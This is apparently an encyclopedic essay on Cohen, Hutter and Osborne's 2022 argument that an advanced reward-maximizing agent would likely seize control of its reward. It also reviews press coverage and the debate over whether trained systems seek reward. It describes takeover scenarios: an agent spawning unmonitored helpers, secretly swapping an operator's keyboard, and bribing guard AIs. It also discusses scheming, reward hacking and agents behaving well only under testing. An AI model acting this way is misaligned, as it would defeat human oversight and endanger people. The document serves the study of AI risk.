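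An agent that can always use more energy to strengthen its defenses competes for that energy with people, who need it to grow food. An article in The Conversation describes a contest for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". People might die even if they posed no threat to the camera, as in Bostrom's account of an AI that turns everything it can reach into infrastructure.

Assumption 5 concerns whether the agent could win such a contest. It holds that if nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some outcome, then an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve it. It is hard to know when no such argument could be found. For example, nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot factor large numbers quickly, but somebody might, so the assumption does not settle whether they can. A skeptic would argue that somebody might similarly prove that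 a particular agent could not take over. Cohen himself thinks one could probably build an enclosure secure enough that an agent confined to it with its operator could not take over.

One interviewer also pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that doing so is very hard, but argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find a way if there were one. He also doubted that rival AIs would keep each other in check for long. If two AIs influenced events mainly by advising people, the first to lose people's trust would lose most of its power. That is a reason to expect one AI to beat the other, but it does not show that either could defeat people who trusted neither.

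Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one in a game if winning is possible. In the contest over energy, people are the suboptimal player. The assumption is almost a definition, because an agent that often lost to people could be called insufficiently advanced. This makes it hard to deny, but it leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent. Cohen thought it plausible, though not particularly likely, that building one would take another 80 years.

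Cohen said that an agent almost certain of its future reward would avoid untried actions, such as taking apart its own computer, because something could go wrong. The same caution applies to fighting people. If leaving them alone carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing all future reward, an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure would make the agent worse off. The agent would therefore have reason to attack only if its chance of losing were smaller than the risk it expected from leaving people alone, which is a stricter condition than being likely to win.

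Using other AIs as guards may not help. Cohen argued that reward-seeking guards would have the same motive as the agent they were guarding. A much more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them if they did not interfere, and he saw no reason for them to refuse. But the guards would have to believe the offer. If a guard gets 90% of the maximum reward at each step for honest work, and would get nothing if the agent broke its promise, it should accept only if it thinks the agent is more than 90% likely to keep its promise.

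Cohen also considered two equally capable agents and expected them to cooperate at people's expense, since a system for deflecting comets would protect both agents' rewards. Designers could instead give them opposite goals, so that one tried to bring the reward to 1 and the other to 0. He compared this to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides and hoping the balls collide above the basket every time.

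### What changed from earlier versions

The argument no longer depends on AIXI's unlimited computation or its particular way of weighing programs, so it could apply to a neural network that met the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues still analyze a "formal idealized agent", but its distinguishing feature is that it learns about its goal from its observations.

The agent therefore has to learn its goal, which changes step 1. AIXI maximizes the reward signal by definition. The agent in the 2022 paper may at first give some weight to the idea that it should improve the world, and it comes to care only about the signal because the experiment rules that idea out. This makes the argument relevant to Russell's proposal that an agent should treat its reward signal as evidence. Such an agent still has to learn what the signal is evidence of, and the proximal hypothesis is one answer.

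Step 2 also has more support than before. Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent already believed in the delusion box, but assumptions 1 to 4 give reasons why an agent would suspect that it can control its reward and would find out whether it can. Assumptions 5 and 6 make explicit what earlier writers had mostly taken for granted about the agent's power.

In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that, given their assumptions, humanity would probably not survive if somebody deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. How likely that outcome is depends on all six assumptions together. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be about 53%, and at 80% each it would be about 26%. The true figures are unknown, and the assumptions are probably not independent, since an agent able to outwit people is also likely to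 be good at thinking of hypotheses. Still, somebody can find every assumption plausible and reasonably doubt the conclusion.

### Designs that might avoid the problem

Cohen recommends looking for designs that violate at least one assumption, and the paper reviews several candidates and the concerns about them. A myopic agent, which cares only about rewards in the near future, would sacrifice a lot by running even a brief test, relative to what it could gain from it.

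Imitation learning uses no reward. The system predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. Cohen argues that a very good imitator would be about as safe as a person, because no human has ever taken over the world, and an imitator that did so would be making an obvious error. Others in AI safety disagree, but he has found none of their arguments convincing. He does worry that people will want systems that do better than the people they imitate. He told Hear This Idea that ideally everybody would stick to imitation and ignore his other suggestions.

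Quantilization is meant to improve on imitation in a controlled way. In the version Cohen describes, the system imitates a person but chooses only among actions that would score above, say, the person's 90th percentile. If the system had the exact probability of the person taking each action, even a much stricter threshold might be safe, because it would still take only actions the person might take.

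But a good imitator should be uncertain in unfamiliar situations. It might assign a probability of one in a million to a plan that no person would follow, because it cannot rule the plan out. Suppose this plan is a takeover that earns the highest possible reward. A system that chooses from the highest-reward tenth of the imitator's predictions selects the takeover with a probability of one in 100,000. A system that chooses from the highest-reward trillionth always selects it, because the plan's probability is greater than one in a trillion. Cohen has worked on an imitator that assigns probabilities only to actions it is confident a person would take. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to decide when to ask for another demonstration.

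Risk aversion works by violating assumption 2. Cohen's pessimistic agent keeps many hypotheses that fit its past and judges each plan by the least favorable one. In the example with 1,000 steps, it would value the test at 599.4, the test's worst result, and would prefer the certain 600 from normal work. The margin is only 0.6, and it disappears if running the test doesn't reduce reward. The agent therefore needs to be pessimistic enough to include other hypotheses, under which unfamiliar actions turn out badly.

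An agent that distrusts everything new would never learn to do anything. Cohen's agent asks a human mentor to act when all its own plans look bad, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. He expects it could also do better than people, but he was unsure how readily it would try promising strategies of its own. Practical versions are at an early stage. Cohen was having difficulty with one, but he praised RAMBO, a system by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. RAMBO trains one neural network to choose actions that earn high rewards, and another to model the world as unfavorably as the past data allow. Its developers tested it on fixed sets of recorded data. Training on such data is much easier to make safe than letting an agent act in the world.

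Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the reward with observations of what people do. The agent assumes that people act for a purpose, infers that purpose and pursues it. In Russell's broader scheme, a machine also learns people's goals by observing their behavior. The formal version is called an assistance game, and Cohen and colleagues describe a similar failure in approximate solutions to such games.

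Suppose a robot learns from recordings of its owner sweeping the floor. The distal hypothesis is that the owner swept to make the floor clean, and the proximal hypothesis is that the owner swept so that recordings of humanlike actions would enter the robot's computer. A robot that accepted the proximal hypothesis would seize the computer and make sure that such recordings kept arriving. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss the proximal hypothesis here than its counterpart about rewards, because it is a strange explanation of most human behavior. It is less strange if the recordings come from people a company pays to demonstrate tasks, since those people do sweep floors to produce data.

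### The 2024 restatement

Cohen and Hutter had already suggested in 2022 that governments might ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell returned to the proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in the journal *Science* in April 2024. They wrote for policymakers and left out the technical discussion of boxes and hypotheses. They argued that a system that maximizes reward has a strong incentive to take control away from people who might withhold the reward.

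They extend the claim from reinforcement learning to all "long-term planning agents". This makes the proposal harder to evade by renaming a training method, but the ambiguity between the distal and proximal hypotheses does not justify including every planner, because an agent with a fixed goal built in by its designers would have no such hypotheses to test. The case against that agent depends on the broader claim that power is useful for many goals, which Goertzel had disputed in his review of Bostrom.

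The main regulatory proposal is to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. It calls for a ban instead of a safety test because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley center where Cohen had become a research fellow, explains that testers may have to give a system an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. If they make escape impossible, a capable agent has every reason to behave well. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that an agent could act harmlessly until a date by which it expects to be in use. Testing weaker systems is less risky because people could still detect and stop their attempts to escape. Those tests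 can provide evidence about the argument's assumptions before anyone builds an agent to which the proposed ban would apply.

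## How the press reported the 2022 paper

*AI Magazine* published the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne at the end of August 2022, and on 6 September Cohen summarized it in a thread of 15 posts on Twitter. Most reporters quoted the third post, which BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind* (2022) reproduces. In that post, Cohen wrote that under the conditions he and his co-authors had identified, "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Cohen called this conclusion much stronger than that of any previous publication.

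The conditions are the paper's six assumptions and the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90% if all these conditions hold, but the chance that they ever will is only 20%. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 18%. Cohen's "likely" refers only to the first figure. The claim that AI will destroy humanity requires both figures to be close to 100%.

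Cohen's post did not list the conditions, so even readers of an article that quoted it in full could not judge how demanding those conditions were.

### Motherboard's article

Motherboard, Vice's technology section, interviewed Cohen and published "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". The article appeared between 6 September, the date of a post by Cohen that it quoted, and 16 September, by which time *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future* (Das, 2022) had repeated material from it.

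The first half of the headline was accurate, because Hutter, one of the authors, worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The second half replaced "likely" with "will" and dropped the conditions. The article itself quoted Cohen's sentence with the conditions included and reported that the paper calls nearly all its assumptions "contestable or conceivably avoidable". But the reporter then listed assumptions that differed from the paper's, including that the AI might resemble humanity, which Cohen's argument does not need. The list also omitted everything about how an agent would come to doubt where its reward comes from.

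The article's technical background was wrong. The reporter introduced the paper by describing generative adversarial networks (GANs) as the most successful AI models of the day. In a GAN, one neural network generates something, such as a picture, and another grades it. The comparison probably appealed to the reporter because the first network is trained to get good grades. But that network does not plan a series of actions, and it has no future rewards to protect. The 2022 paper is about agents that plan for future rewards and run experiments to learn what causes them. Readers who knew how GANs work could reasonably have dismissed the argument as absurd, and others might have concluded that picture generators were about to become dangerous.

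Other sites made the mistake worse when they reused the material. ForkLog reported in *Scientists warn that superintelligent AI threatens humanity* that the researchers had based their study on GANs, which a reporter had mentioned only as background.

Motherboard printed passages from the paper that show how a takeover might begin. With only an internet connection, an agent could create large numbers of helpers that nobody monitors. One helper might buy, steal or build a robot and program it to replace the human operator and send the agent high rewards. Another might swap the operator's keyboard for a faulty one that reverses the effect of certain keys. The agent could then find out whether its reward depends on the operator's intentions or on the keys, and people would blame the keyboard. This example answers the objection that people would notice the experiment and switch the agent off.

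The article also quoted Khadijah Abdurahman, the director of We Be Imagining at Columbia University, who thought the whole subject a distraction. She was not worried about a superintelligent AI and said that such a worry "seems like a fear of God". She was concerned about algorithms already in use in the American child welfare system, where, she argued, they classify Black families as pathological and shape which families can exist at all. Her argument is about what deserves attention now and does not bear on whether a reward-maximizing agent would behave as Cohen predicted. Cohen told Motherboard that his argument might make people more suspicious of the systems they already use, though he added that they could reach that conclusion without his paper.

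### From "likely" to "will soon"

In *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, published on 14 September, Felton (2022) explained the thought experiment better than most reporters did. He covered the agent's two hypotheses about its reward and the test it runs to choose between them. He also said that the scenario requires an AI that could beat people at any game as easily as people beat chimpanzees.

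Felton's headline credited a DeepMind scientist with words that Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, had written. The quotation below it omitted the preceding phrase, "Under the conditions we have identified", which appears nowhere in the article. In Felton's account of the stolen robot, the agent persuades a human helper to get it, whereas in the paper the agent creates its own helpers. His version makes the plan depend on a willing accomplice, which gives people another chance to stop it.

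Victor Tangermann relied on Motherboard's interview for his Futurism article, *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*. He kept "likely" in the headline and quoted Cohen's sentence in full, but he mentioned the assumptions again only in his last sentence, after reporting that the researchers saw little anyone could do about the threat.

The Independent's headline, *‘Existential catastrophe’ caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*, went further. Cohen had argued almost the opposite. He told Motherboard that there was no point in racing to build such an AI, because any race would rest on the mistaken belief that people know how to control it. He thought building it would not be useful "unless we do some serious work now" on control. The paper also reviews designs that might avoid the problem. People could therefore prevent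 the catastrophe by not building such an AI, or perhaps by building it differently.

The Independent also quoted Cohen as writing that these possibilities, "however theoretical", mean that people should progress slowly, if at all, toward more powerful AI. Motherboard's article has the same sentence without quotation marks, as the reporter's own comment. In both articles, it directly follows a quotation about losing being "fatal", so The Independent probably mistook the reporter's comment for part of the quotation, but if Cohen wrote it, Motherboard used his words without credit.

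In the same article, The Independent presented a 2016 paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, as a safeguard that DeepMind had already proposed. That paper outlines a way to keep machines from ignoring commands to turn off. The article gave no reason to think this method would work on an agent able to replace its operator.

BGR added "soon" to its headline, although it wrote in the article only that AI was likely to rise up "one day". Cohen has acknowledged that a sufficiently advanced agent could be 80 years away. BGR also changed "likely" to "very likely", even though it showed the post in which Cohen had written "likely".

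BGR's account of the argument was confused too. It said the paper's chief assumption was that an AI's interference with its rewards would have very bad consequences. That is the paper's conclusion, and assuming it would make the argument circular. BGR also described the camera experiment as a test that forces the agent to reach a certain number. In the paper, the agent designs the experiment itself to find out what determines its reward.

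Das's headline used a weaker word, "might", which was closer to what the paper supports than most of the other headlines. The paper claims that catastrophe is likely under certain conditions, and if nobody knows how probable those conditions are, it follows only that catastrophe might happen. But her opening sentence claimed a "high probability". A picture caption in her article also said the paper had compared the fear of AI to the fear of an alien invasion. Motherboard's reporter had made that comparison as a criticism of the paper, to suggest that the fear of AI was an old anxiety in a new form.

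Das and Tangermann both wrote, in nearly the same words, that machines will eventually have an incentive to break their creators' rules. Motherboard and The Independent wrote of an agent that cheats. These descriptions suggest that the agent disobeys its program. In the paper, it maximizes the reward signal, as its designers built it to do. Readers who think of this as cheating might expect stricter rules or better supervision to help, but those measures don't change what the agent is maximizing.

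The headlines continued for at least another week. Mind Matters (2022) quoted a 20 September report by Kevin Hughes with a headline describing AI as "likely to WIPE OUT humanity". In *Research paper from Oxford and Google DeepMind says AI will replace humans*, published on 21 September, Kandra (2022) made clear that by "replace" she meant extinction. BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity* described a robot called Ameca promising that machines will never take over, and jokingly invented the researchers' reply, "We don't believe you."

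The alarm in the coverage came from Cohen himself, who called his conclusion stronger than any before it and wrote that losing a competition for the last available energy would be fatal. Most articles quoted the first statement in full, including its conditions. The worst distortions were in the headlines, which many people read without opening the article.

### Whose paper it was

The headlines also changed the paper's attribution. Motherboard had written that a DeepMind researcher co-authored it. Kandra's headline attributed it to Oxford and Google DeepMind, and a caption on her page called it a "Google Deepmind Paper". Two of the three authors, Cohen and Osborne, were at Oxford.

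After Motherboard's article appeared, DeepMind asked for its name to be removed. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that, according to the company, the journal had listed Hutter's DeepMind affiliation in "error", and he had contributed only in his university position. A spokesperson said that DeepMind "was not involved in this work" and that the authors had requested corrections. Cohen asked Motherboard for a similar correction. Motherboard added the company's statement to the end of its original article but kept the headline, because its policy was to correct headlines only for factual errors.

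The reporters had good reason to mention DeepMind. The journal listed Hutter's affiliations as DeepMind and the Australian National University (ANU), and on his home page he describes himself as a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor at ANU. Journals normally print the affiliations that authors give them, so a reporter had no grounds to suspect a mistake.

DeepMind's account may also be true. An employer is not responsible for everything its staff publish, and many academics who work in industry do some of their research through a university. If the company had no part in the work, "DeepMind researcher co-authors paper" is still accurate, but "research paper from DeepMind" is not. Motherboard's policy therefore protected the part of its headline that DeepMind objected to. There was a better case for correcting the words "AI Will Eliminate Humanity", since the paper does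 not claim this unconditionally.

When Vice published its second article, the journal still listed DeepMind. None of the reports records whether the journal later removed the name.

Vice took the episode as evidence that Google distances itself from research that embarrasses it, and compared Hutter's case to that of Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher who co-authored a paper on the ethics of large machine learning models in 2020. According to Vice, Google demanded that she retract the paper and remove her name, then fired her. Gebru responded to Motherboard's first article by recalling that she had asked Google if she could publish under a different affiliation and "was met with laughter". Margaret Mitchell, another researcher whom Google fired, said Google had told them it had full say over what they published while they worked there.

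The comparison raises a fair question about why one researcher could publish without the company's name and another could not. But Vice did not report that DeepMind tried to make Hutter withdraw his paper or penalized him for it, and Hutter also had a university post under which he could publish. The evidence shows that DeepMind did not want people to read the paper as the company's view, but it does not show that DeepMind suppressed the paper.

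DeepMind declined to tell Vice whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions. It mentioned the wide range of views among its staff and the effort it puts into safety. Its denial of involvement is therefore not evidence that its researchers had found a flaw in the argument.

### The authors' own account

Cohen and Hutter explained the paper to general readers in The Conversation. They began with reinforcement learning and did not mention GANs. They cited its successes, including new designs for nuclear fusion reactors and programs that win at chess and Go, but wrote that a specialist asked to train a robot to tend a botanical garden might just laugh. Readers of the article would not have thought that the dangerous agents already existed. The University of Oxford's summary was more explicit. It begins by describing the subject as "AI that does not yet exist" and quotes Cohen as saying that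 there is still plenty of time to act.

The two authors corrected the idea of a cheating machine without mentioning the press. They wrote that advanced systems would probably turn against human interests even if no evil or foolish person gave them the wrong rewards. They also addressed armed forces that might hope to use such an agent against an enemy. A weapon has to be "destructive and directable", they argued, and this agent would be only destructive, because whoever deployed it could not choose its target.

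Cohen and Hutter's article does not number the assumptions, but a careful reader can find versions of all six. Cohen and Hutter conceded that the assumptions might feel like a lot and asked readers to note how plausible each one was. They did not mention the exceptions that Cohen has discussed elsewhere, such as an agent that only plays chess, so readers had little help in finding reasons for doubt.

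Some sentences in the 2022 paper also came close to the headlines. Near the start, its authors wrote that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent, but they left the assumptions for later. Near the end, they wrote that there "would be no energy available for us to survive", without a qualifier such as "likely", though the same sentence states the two assumptions about the agent's power. A hurried reporter could have drawn a frightening headline from either sentence.

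The Decoder reprinted the article with a byline that describes Hutter only as a professor at ANU. This fits DeepMind's account of his contribution, but it is weak evidence for that account if the authors chose the byline after the dispute. The site also wrote in a short summary that an advanced AI trained with reinforcement learning "would conflict with human survival". The summary did not include the word "likely" or mention any assumptions, even though the authors' full explanation was on the same page.

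## Do trained systems seek reward? Objections and replies

Specialists disagreed about whether training with rewards produces an agent that pursues reward, a question few reporters mentioned. AIXI maximizes its reward signal because its equation requires it to, but nobody writes such an equation into a neural network. Engineers adjust the network until it earns high rewards, and the resulting network may pursue something else, in which case step 1 of the argument fails. Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, made this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), about a month before the 2022 paper appeared. Cohen has since answered it in an interview, an essay and online discussions.

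### What reward does in training

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives the usual account of training as a search for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the AI's expected reward. People can give the rewards themselves or use a program, which may be another neural network that predicts how a person would rate the behavior.

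Turner agrees that training selects for high reward, but he denies that the selected policy must therefore want reward. He had in mind mainly policy-gradient methods, the simplest of which updates the network after each action as follows:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π is the probability that the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, and α is a small step size. The update makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a larger reward *R* makes the change larger. The reward has no other role, so the network does not have to receive it as an input, predict it or have any concept of it.

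Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about trash and cans. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can see that pressing it would make it more inclined to press it again, which is of no use to a robot that cares about trash. The robot might even avoid the button because it foresees that pressing it would lead it to stop collecting trash. Hibbard had given a similar reason for not taking methamphetamine.

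A forum commenter had earlier drawn the same distinction while arguing about whether an AI would tape down its own reward button. The commenter called the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights "really dull" and accused the other side of confusing it with the intelligent network it produces. On this view, the trained AI would press the button only if it wanted exactly the change that pressing it would make to the AI itself.

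Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward, which seems to count against Turner's view. He replies that the conditions for these proofs do not hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If a robot has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of pressing its own button and trains for a million steps, the chance that it ever presses the button is about 0.1%. Unless it does, the reward for pressing never affects its training. The chance would be much higher for a robot that could think of the button and try it on purpose. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can predict how pressing it would change the AI itself.

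He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. The 2022 paper's example of the box and the camera has the same ambiguity. Cohen expects a capable agent to notice the ambiguity and run a test to resolve it, but Turner expects training to settle what the agent cares about before it can run one.

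Turner exempts AIXI from his objection. He accepts that it would kill its users and then wirehead forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. But he considers this irrelevant in practice, because he knows of no training method that approaches AIXI as it improves. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the world. He expected similar conclusions for many agents that do plan with a model, but thought the answer probably depended on how much of their computation was search while acting. He did not claim that a trained system could never care about reward for its own sake, since he accepted that some people care strongly about it in that way.

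Turner's essay undermines the claim that the agent would take over for the sake of reward, but it does not show that the agent would leave people in control. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to keep people from changing its values, which he calls power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. A robot devoted to collecting trash could still lock its owner out of the control room, as could the O-maximizer that resists changes to its utility function.

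### Cohen's replies

The interviewers at Hear This Idea put the objection to Cohen by comparing training to dog breeding. A breeder who always picks the best of ten dogs gets dogs that do the trick, though none of them ever learns that anyone was selecting. In reply, Cohen set the word "reward" aside and returned to his example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent can learn what counts as success only from something it observes, such as the score. It therefore treats some observations as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with the physical process that delivers them. A chatbot might treat praise from its user in the same way, and could then consider tampering with what its microphone picks up.

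Cohen developed this reply in a long essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which he entered for a prize. In it he argues that an agent that has to learn its task from rewards cannot collect them well without trying to. His opponents on Twitter answered that an agent could start with a rough idea of success in a game and revise it while playing, as people do. Cohen replied that using the score to revise one's idea of success, and then pursuing success, is the same as deliberately maximizing reward.

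A commenter on the essay objected that this doesn't establish the agent's motive. The commenter argued that a monk may believe narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because he knows they would change his goals. Likewise, an agent might pursue a high score because it enjoys games. Cohen answered that the prediction doesn't depend on the deeper motive, just as we can predict what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House even if we don't know why he wants to.

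This answer works only when an agent's motive leads to the same behavior as seeking a high score would. People who play chess for pleasure and people who play for prize money both try hard to win, but only those playing for money might want to falsify the result. The takeover argument concerns cases like the falsified result, in which an agent can raise its score without doing its task.

Cohen's better reply is that once a policy has learned to find out what produces the score and then produce it, it should at least consider this strategy in other settings where it would work. Turner's essay similarly suggests that if an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward help with all of them, while thoughts about mazes help with only one. He added that the same training reinforces doing the tasks themselves, so the outcome remains uncertain.

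Both men also appeal to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main goal. Turner takes this to show that selecting for something does not reliably produce an agent that pursues it. Cohen told Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and crude and learns only from lives people have actually led, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. He said a training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and correct the policy in advance. His reply is about future algorithms, and he concedes that a weak selection process may produce something that does not maximize reward in any meaningful sense.

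They also disagree about why most people do not live for hits of dopamine. Cohen credited innate drives, such as sexual attraction, and accused his opponents of assuming that the brain learns all its goals from rewards. The commenter who had described the monk replied that Cohen had misread their theory, which includes genetically fixed reward circuits and a kind of learning that does not use rewards. The human case is weak evidence for either side, because an artificial network does not have human instincts or a human childhood.

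The type of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern also complained that such posts mention systems like AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves before playing one, only in passing. Such a system uses its prediction of the result in every decision, so it comes much closer to satisfying step 1. But AlphaZero plans inside a game whose rules determine the winner, and none of the moves it considers would change how the computer records the score. The other steps need a system that searches this way and also models the physical process that produces its reward.

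### Learning to predict the grader

In the same month as Turner's essay, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a company that uses human feedback to train one large network on many kinds of tasks until it can do scientific research. She argued that such training favors a system that understands how people grade it.

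Suppose people grade 100 pieces of work and misjudge five of them, rewarding answers that only look right. A system that always does what the graders intended earns 95 rewards, while one that gives whatever answer they will reward earns 100. Training therefore pushes toward the second system whenever the graders make a mistake. Cotra called the resulting behavior "playing the training game". While people are in control, such a system behaves well where they can check its work, but it has a reason to take control of its rewards once it can.

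Turner's objection applies here too, because the five mistakes might teach the network only narrow habits, such as a confident tone. But Cotra argued that a system with almost any long-term aim, not only reward, would have reason to score well in training and seize control later. Her version therefore still stands if Turner is right about reward, provided that training produces some long-term aim that people would not share.

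In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann accept that a network may learn goals tied to the physical implementation of its reward. They call these "feedback-mechanism-related goals" and credit the idea to the 2022 paper by Cohen and his co-authors. They count them among several kinds of goal that can correlate with reward. Another is being as convincing as possible, which earns more reward than honesty when supervisors hold false beliefs. They note that this goal may appear only in larger models. Small language models tend to ignore consistently false labels in a prompt's examples, while larger ones detect the pattern and produce more falsehoods.

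Ngo and his co-authors also reject the hope that a very capable AI would understand what its developers really wanted and adopt that goal. The AI's goals are selected by a simple optimization algorithm for low training error and other features, such as simplicity, regardless of whether the goals are good. This is close to Turner's picture of training, yet they conclude from it that reward-related goals are a serious possibility. One can therefore accept Turner's account of how reward shapes a network and still disagree with him about the likely result.

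Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, distinguished two kinds of system in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" values the reward it gets within one training episode. A schemer tries to perform well in training so that it can gain power later, which it wants for some further purpose. Because both try to score well, their scores may look the same. Carlsmith considered the schemer more dangerous and estimated a roughly 25% chance that using ordinary training methods to build goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme would produce one.

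His distinction bears on step 4. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a takeover would require 10,000, a system that values only reward within the episode gains nothing by starting one. It might also help its overseers, for example by pointing out ways to cheat if they reward it for that, whereas a schemer has reason to hide them. The 2022 argument applies only to a system that values reward over a long period, and success in short training episodes does not by itself select for one. But a reward seeker could still become dangerous if it could extend the episode, or if developers trained it on tasks that last for months.

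### Doubts about inductive bias

The 2022 paper assumes that an advanced agent has no large built-in bias toward the distal hypothesis, which holds that its reward tracks what people care about. Turner's examples suggest that training could create such a bias unintentionally, because the robot deals with trash throughout training and almost never with the button. In a 2023 discussion of whether an AI would more naturally learn the intended goal or "maximize reward", Cohen replied that sufficiently advanced agents would have to test several explanations of their rewards or fail at certain tasks.

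The assumption would also fail if useful AI did not need to deal with the real world at all. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, and both work on small, abstract problems. Cohen replies in his prize essay that people chose those problems because they saw the solutions would be useful. An AI capable enough to be dangerous could choose such problems better than people can, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one problem.

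He also expects developers to start from networks that already have a detailed model of the world, which would make the proximal hypothesis, that reward tracks the physical signal, easy to consider. Large language models fit this expectation, since they are trained on text about computers and rewards before anyone trains them with rewards. But that text also includes a great deal about what people want from an assistant, so it makes both hypotheses easier to represent, and we can't infer from this which one will guide the model's actions.

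Cohen's last argument is that an agent that dismisses a reasonable hypothesis without evidence is dogmatic, and dogmatism usually makes people less competent. This is persuasive for hypotheses about how the world works but less so for goals, because a person can consider the possibility that life is only about pleasure, understand it perfectly and go on caring about other things.

He quantified his doubts by estimating how many very advanced agents would have the protective bias if their developers took no care to keep his argument from applying. He gave a 25% chance that at least 35% of them would, and a 3% chance that at least 90% would. He described all his figures as deliberately optimistic. His estimates for every route by which humanity might survive add up to 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe. Governments or smaller groups that successfully prevent dangerous AI account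 for 48 of the 61 points, and the chance that almost nobody builds it carelessly accounts for another 3.

Cohen assigns the remaining 10 points to the possibility that every carelessly built agent breaks at least one of the paper's assumptions. He keeps this figure low because a single exception would be enough for a catastrophe. That reasoning works for assumptions that fail for some agents and hold for others, but Turner's objection, if it is right, would apply to all systems that developers train in a certain way. A reader who gave the objection a 30% chance of covering every carelessly built agent would replace the 10 with at least 30, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 19% or less. At 50%, the survival routes would add up to 101%, and Cohen's sum would no longer establish a minimum risk.

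Cohen's essay also covers a case that the paper handled poorly, in which an agent stops receiving rewards after training and knows this. Such an agent cannot test what its rewards depended on, so it would do best to act on both hypotheses at once. In the example of the magic box, it would put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, then devote vast resources both to protecting the paper and to raising the number on the box, which means improving the world. Many language models are in a similar position, because their developers stop training them before release. Cohen thinks stopping training might prevent a catastrophe, but he expects most developers to prefer agents that keep learning.

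### Would more resources always help?

Critics have also doubted that an agent in control of its reward would keep gathering resources. In the forum argument about the taped-down button, one participant suggested that an AI able to bypass the button could also tamper with the clock that counts how long it has been rewarded, and would then gain nothing by guarding the tape. Another thought that an AI whose reward stayed at the maximum whatever it did could no longer tell a good plan from a bad one, so the hack would disable it. The participant who had predicted that the AI would guard the tape concluded that such systems would be easy to kill.

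An interviewer at Hear This Idea similarly asked whether an agent could erase its memory of missed rewards. Cohen replied that no model of the world that fits the agent's experience predicts more reward from doing so. The same reasoning applies to the point about the disabled planner. The agent chooses its plan before the hack, while it can still compare plans, and it expects less reward from a plan that leaves people free to undo the hack than from one that stops them first. It could build machines to guard the hack afterwards.

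This reply is weaker if the agent can tamper with its clock. Suppose an agent counts rewards per cycle of its own computation and has a million cycles left. If it can speed itself up to 1,000 cycles per second and give itself the maximum reward in each, it collects all the reward it could ever get in about 17 minutes. It only needs to keep people from interfering for that long, and has no use for defences that would last longer. An agent with no last cycle, however, always has more reward to collect no matter how fast it runs, so each further reduction in risk still adds to its expected total. How much an agent would gain from taking more resources therefore depends on how its designers, or its training, have defined the future it cares about.

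### Experiments with trained models

Researchers can now look for some of this behavior in real systems. They often use "reward hacking" to mean several things, and the argument requires distinguishing three of them.

| Behavior | Hypothetical example | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a grader | A model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem | Training or instructions made a high score attractive in this task |
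| Valuing reward | A model gives up a finished task for a higher score that serves no other purpose | The model satisfies step 1 |
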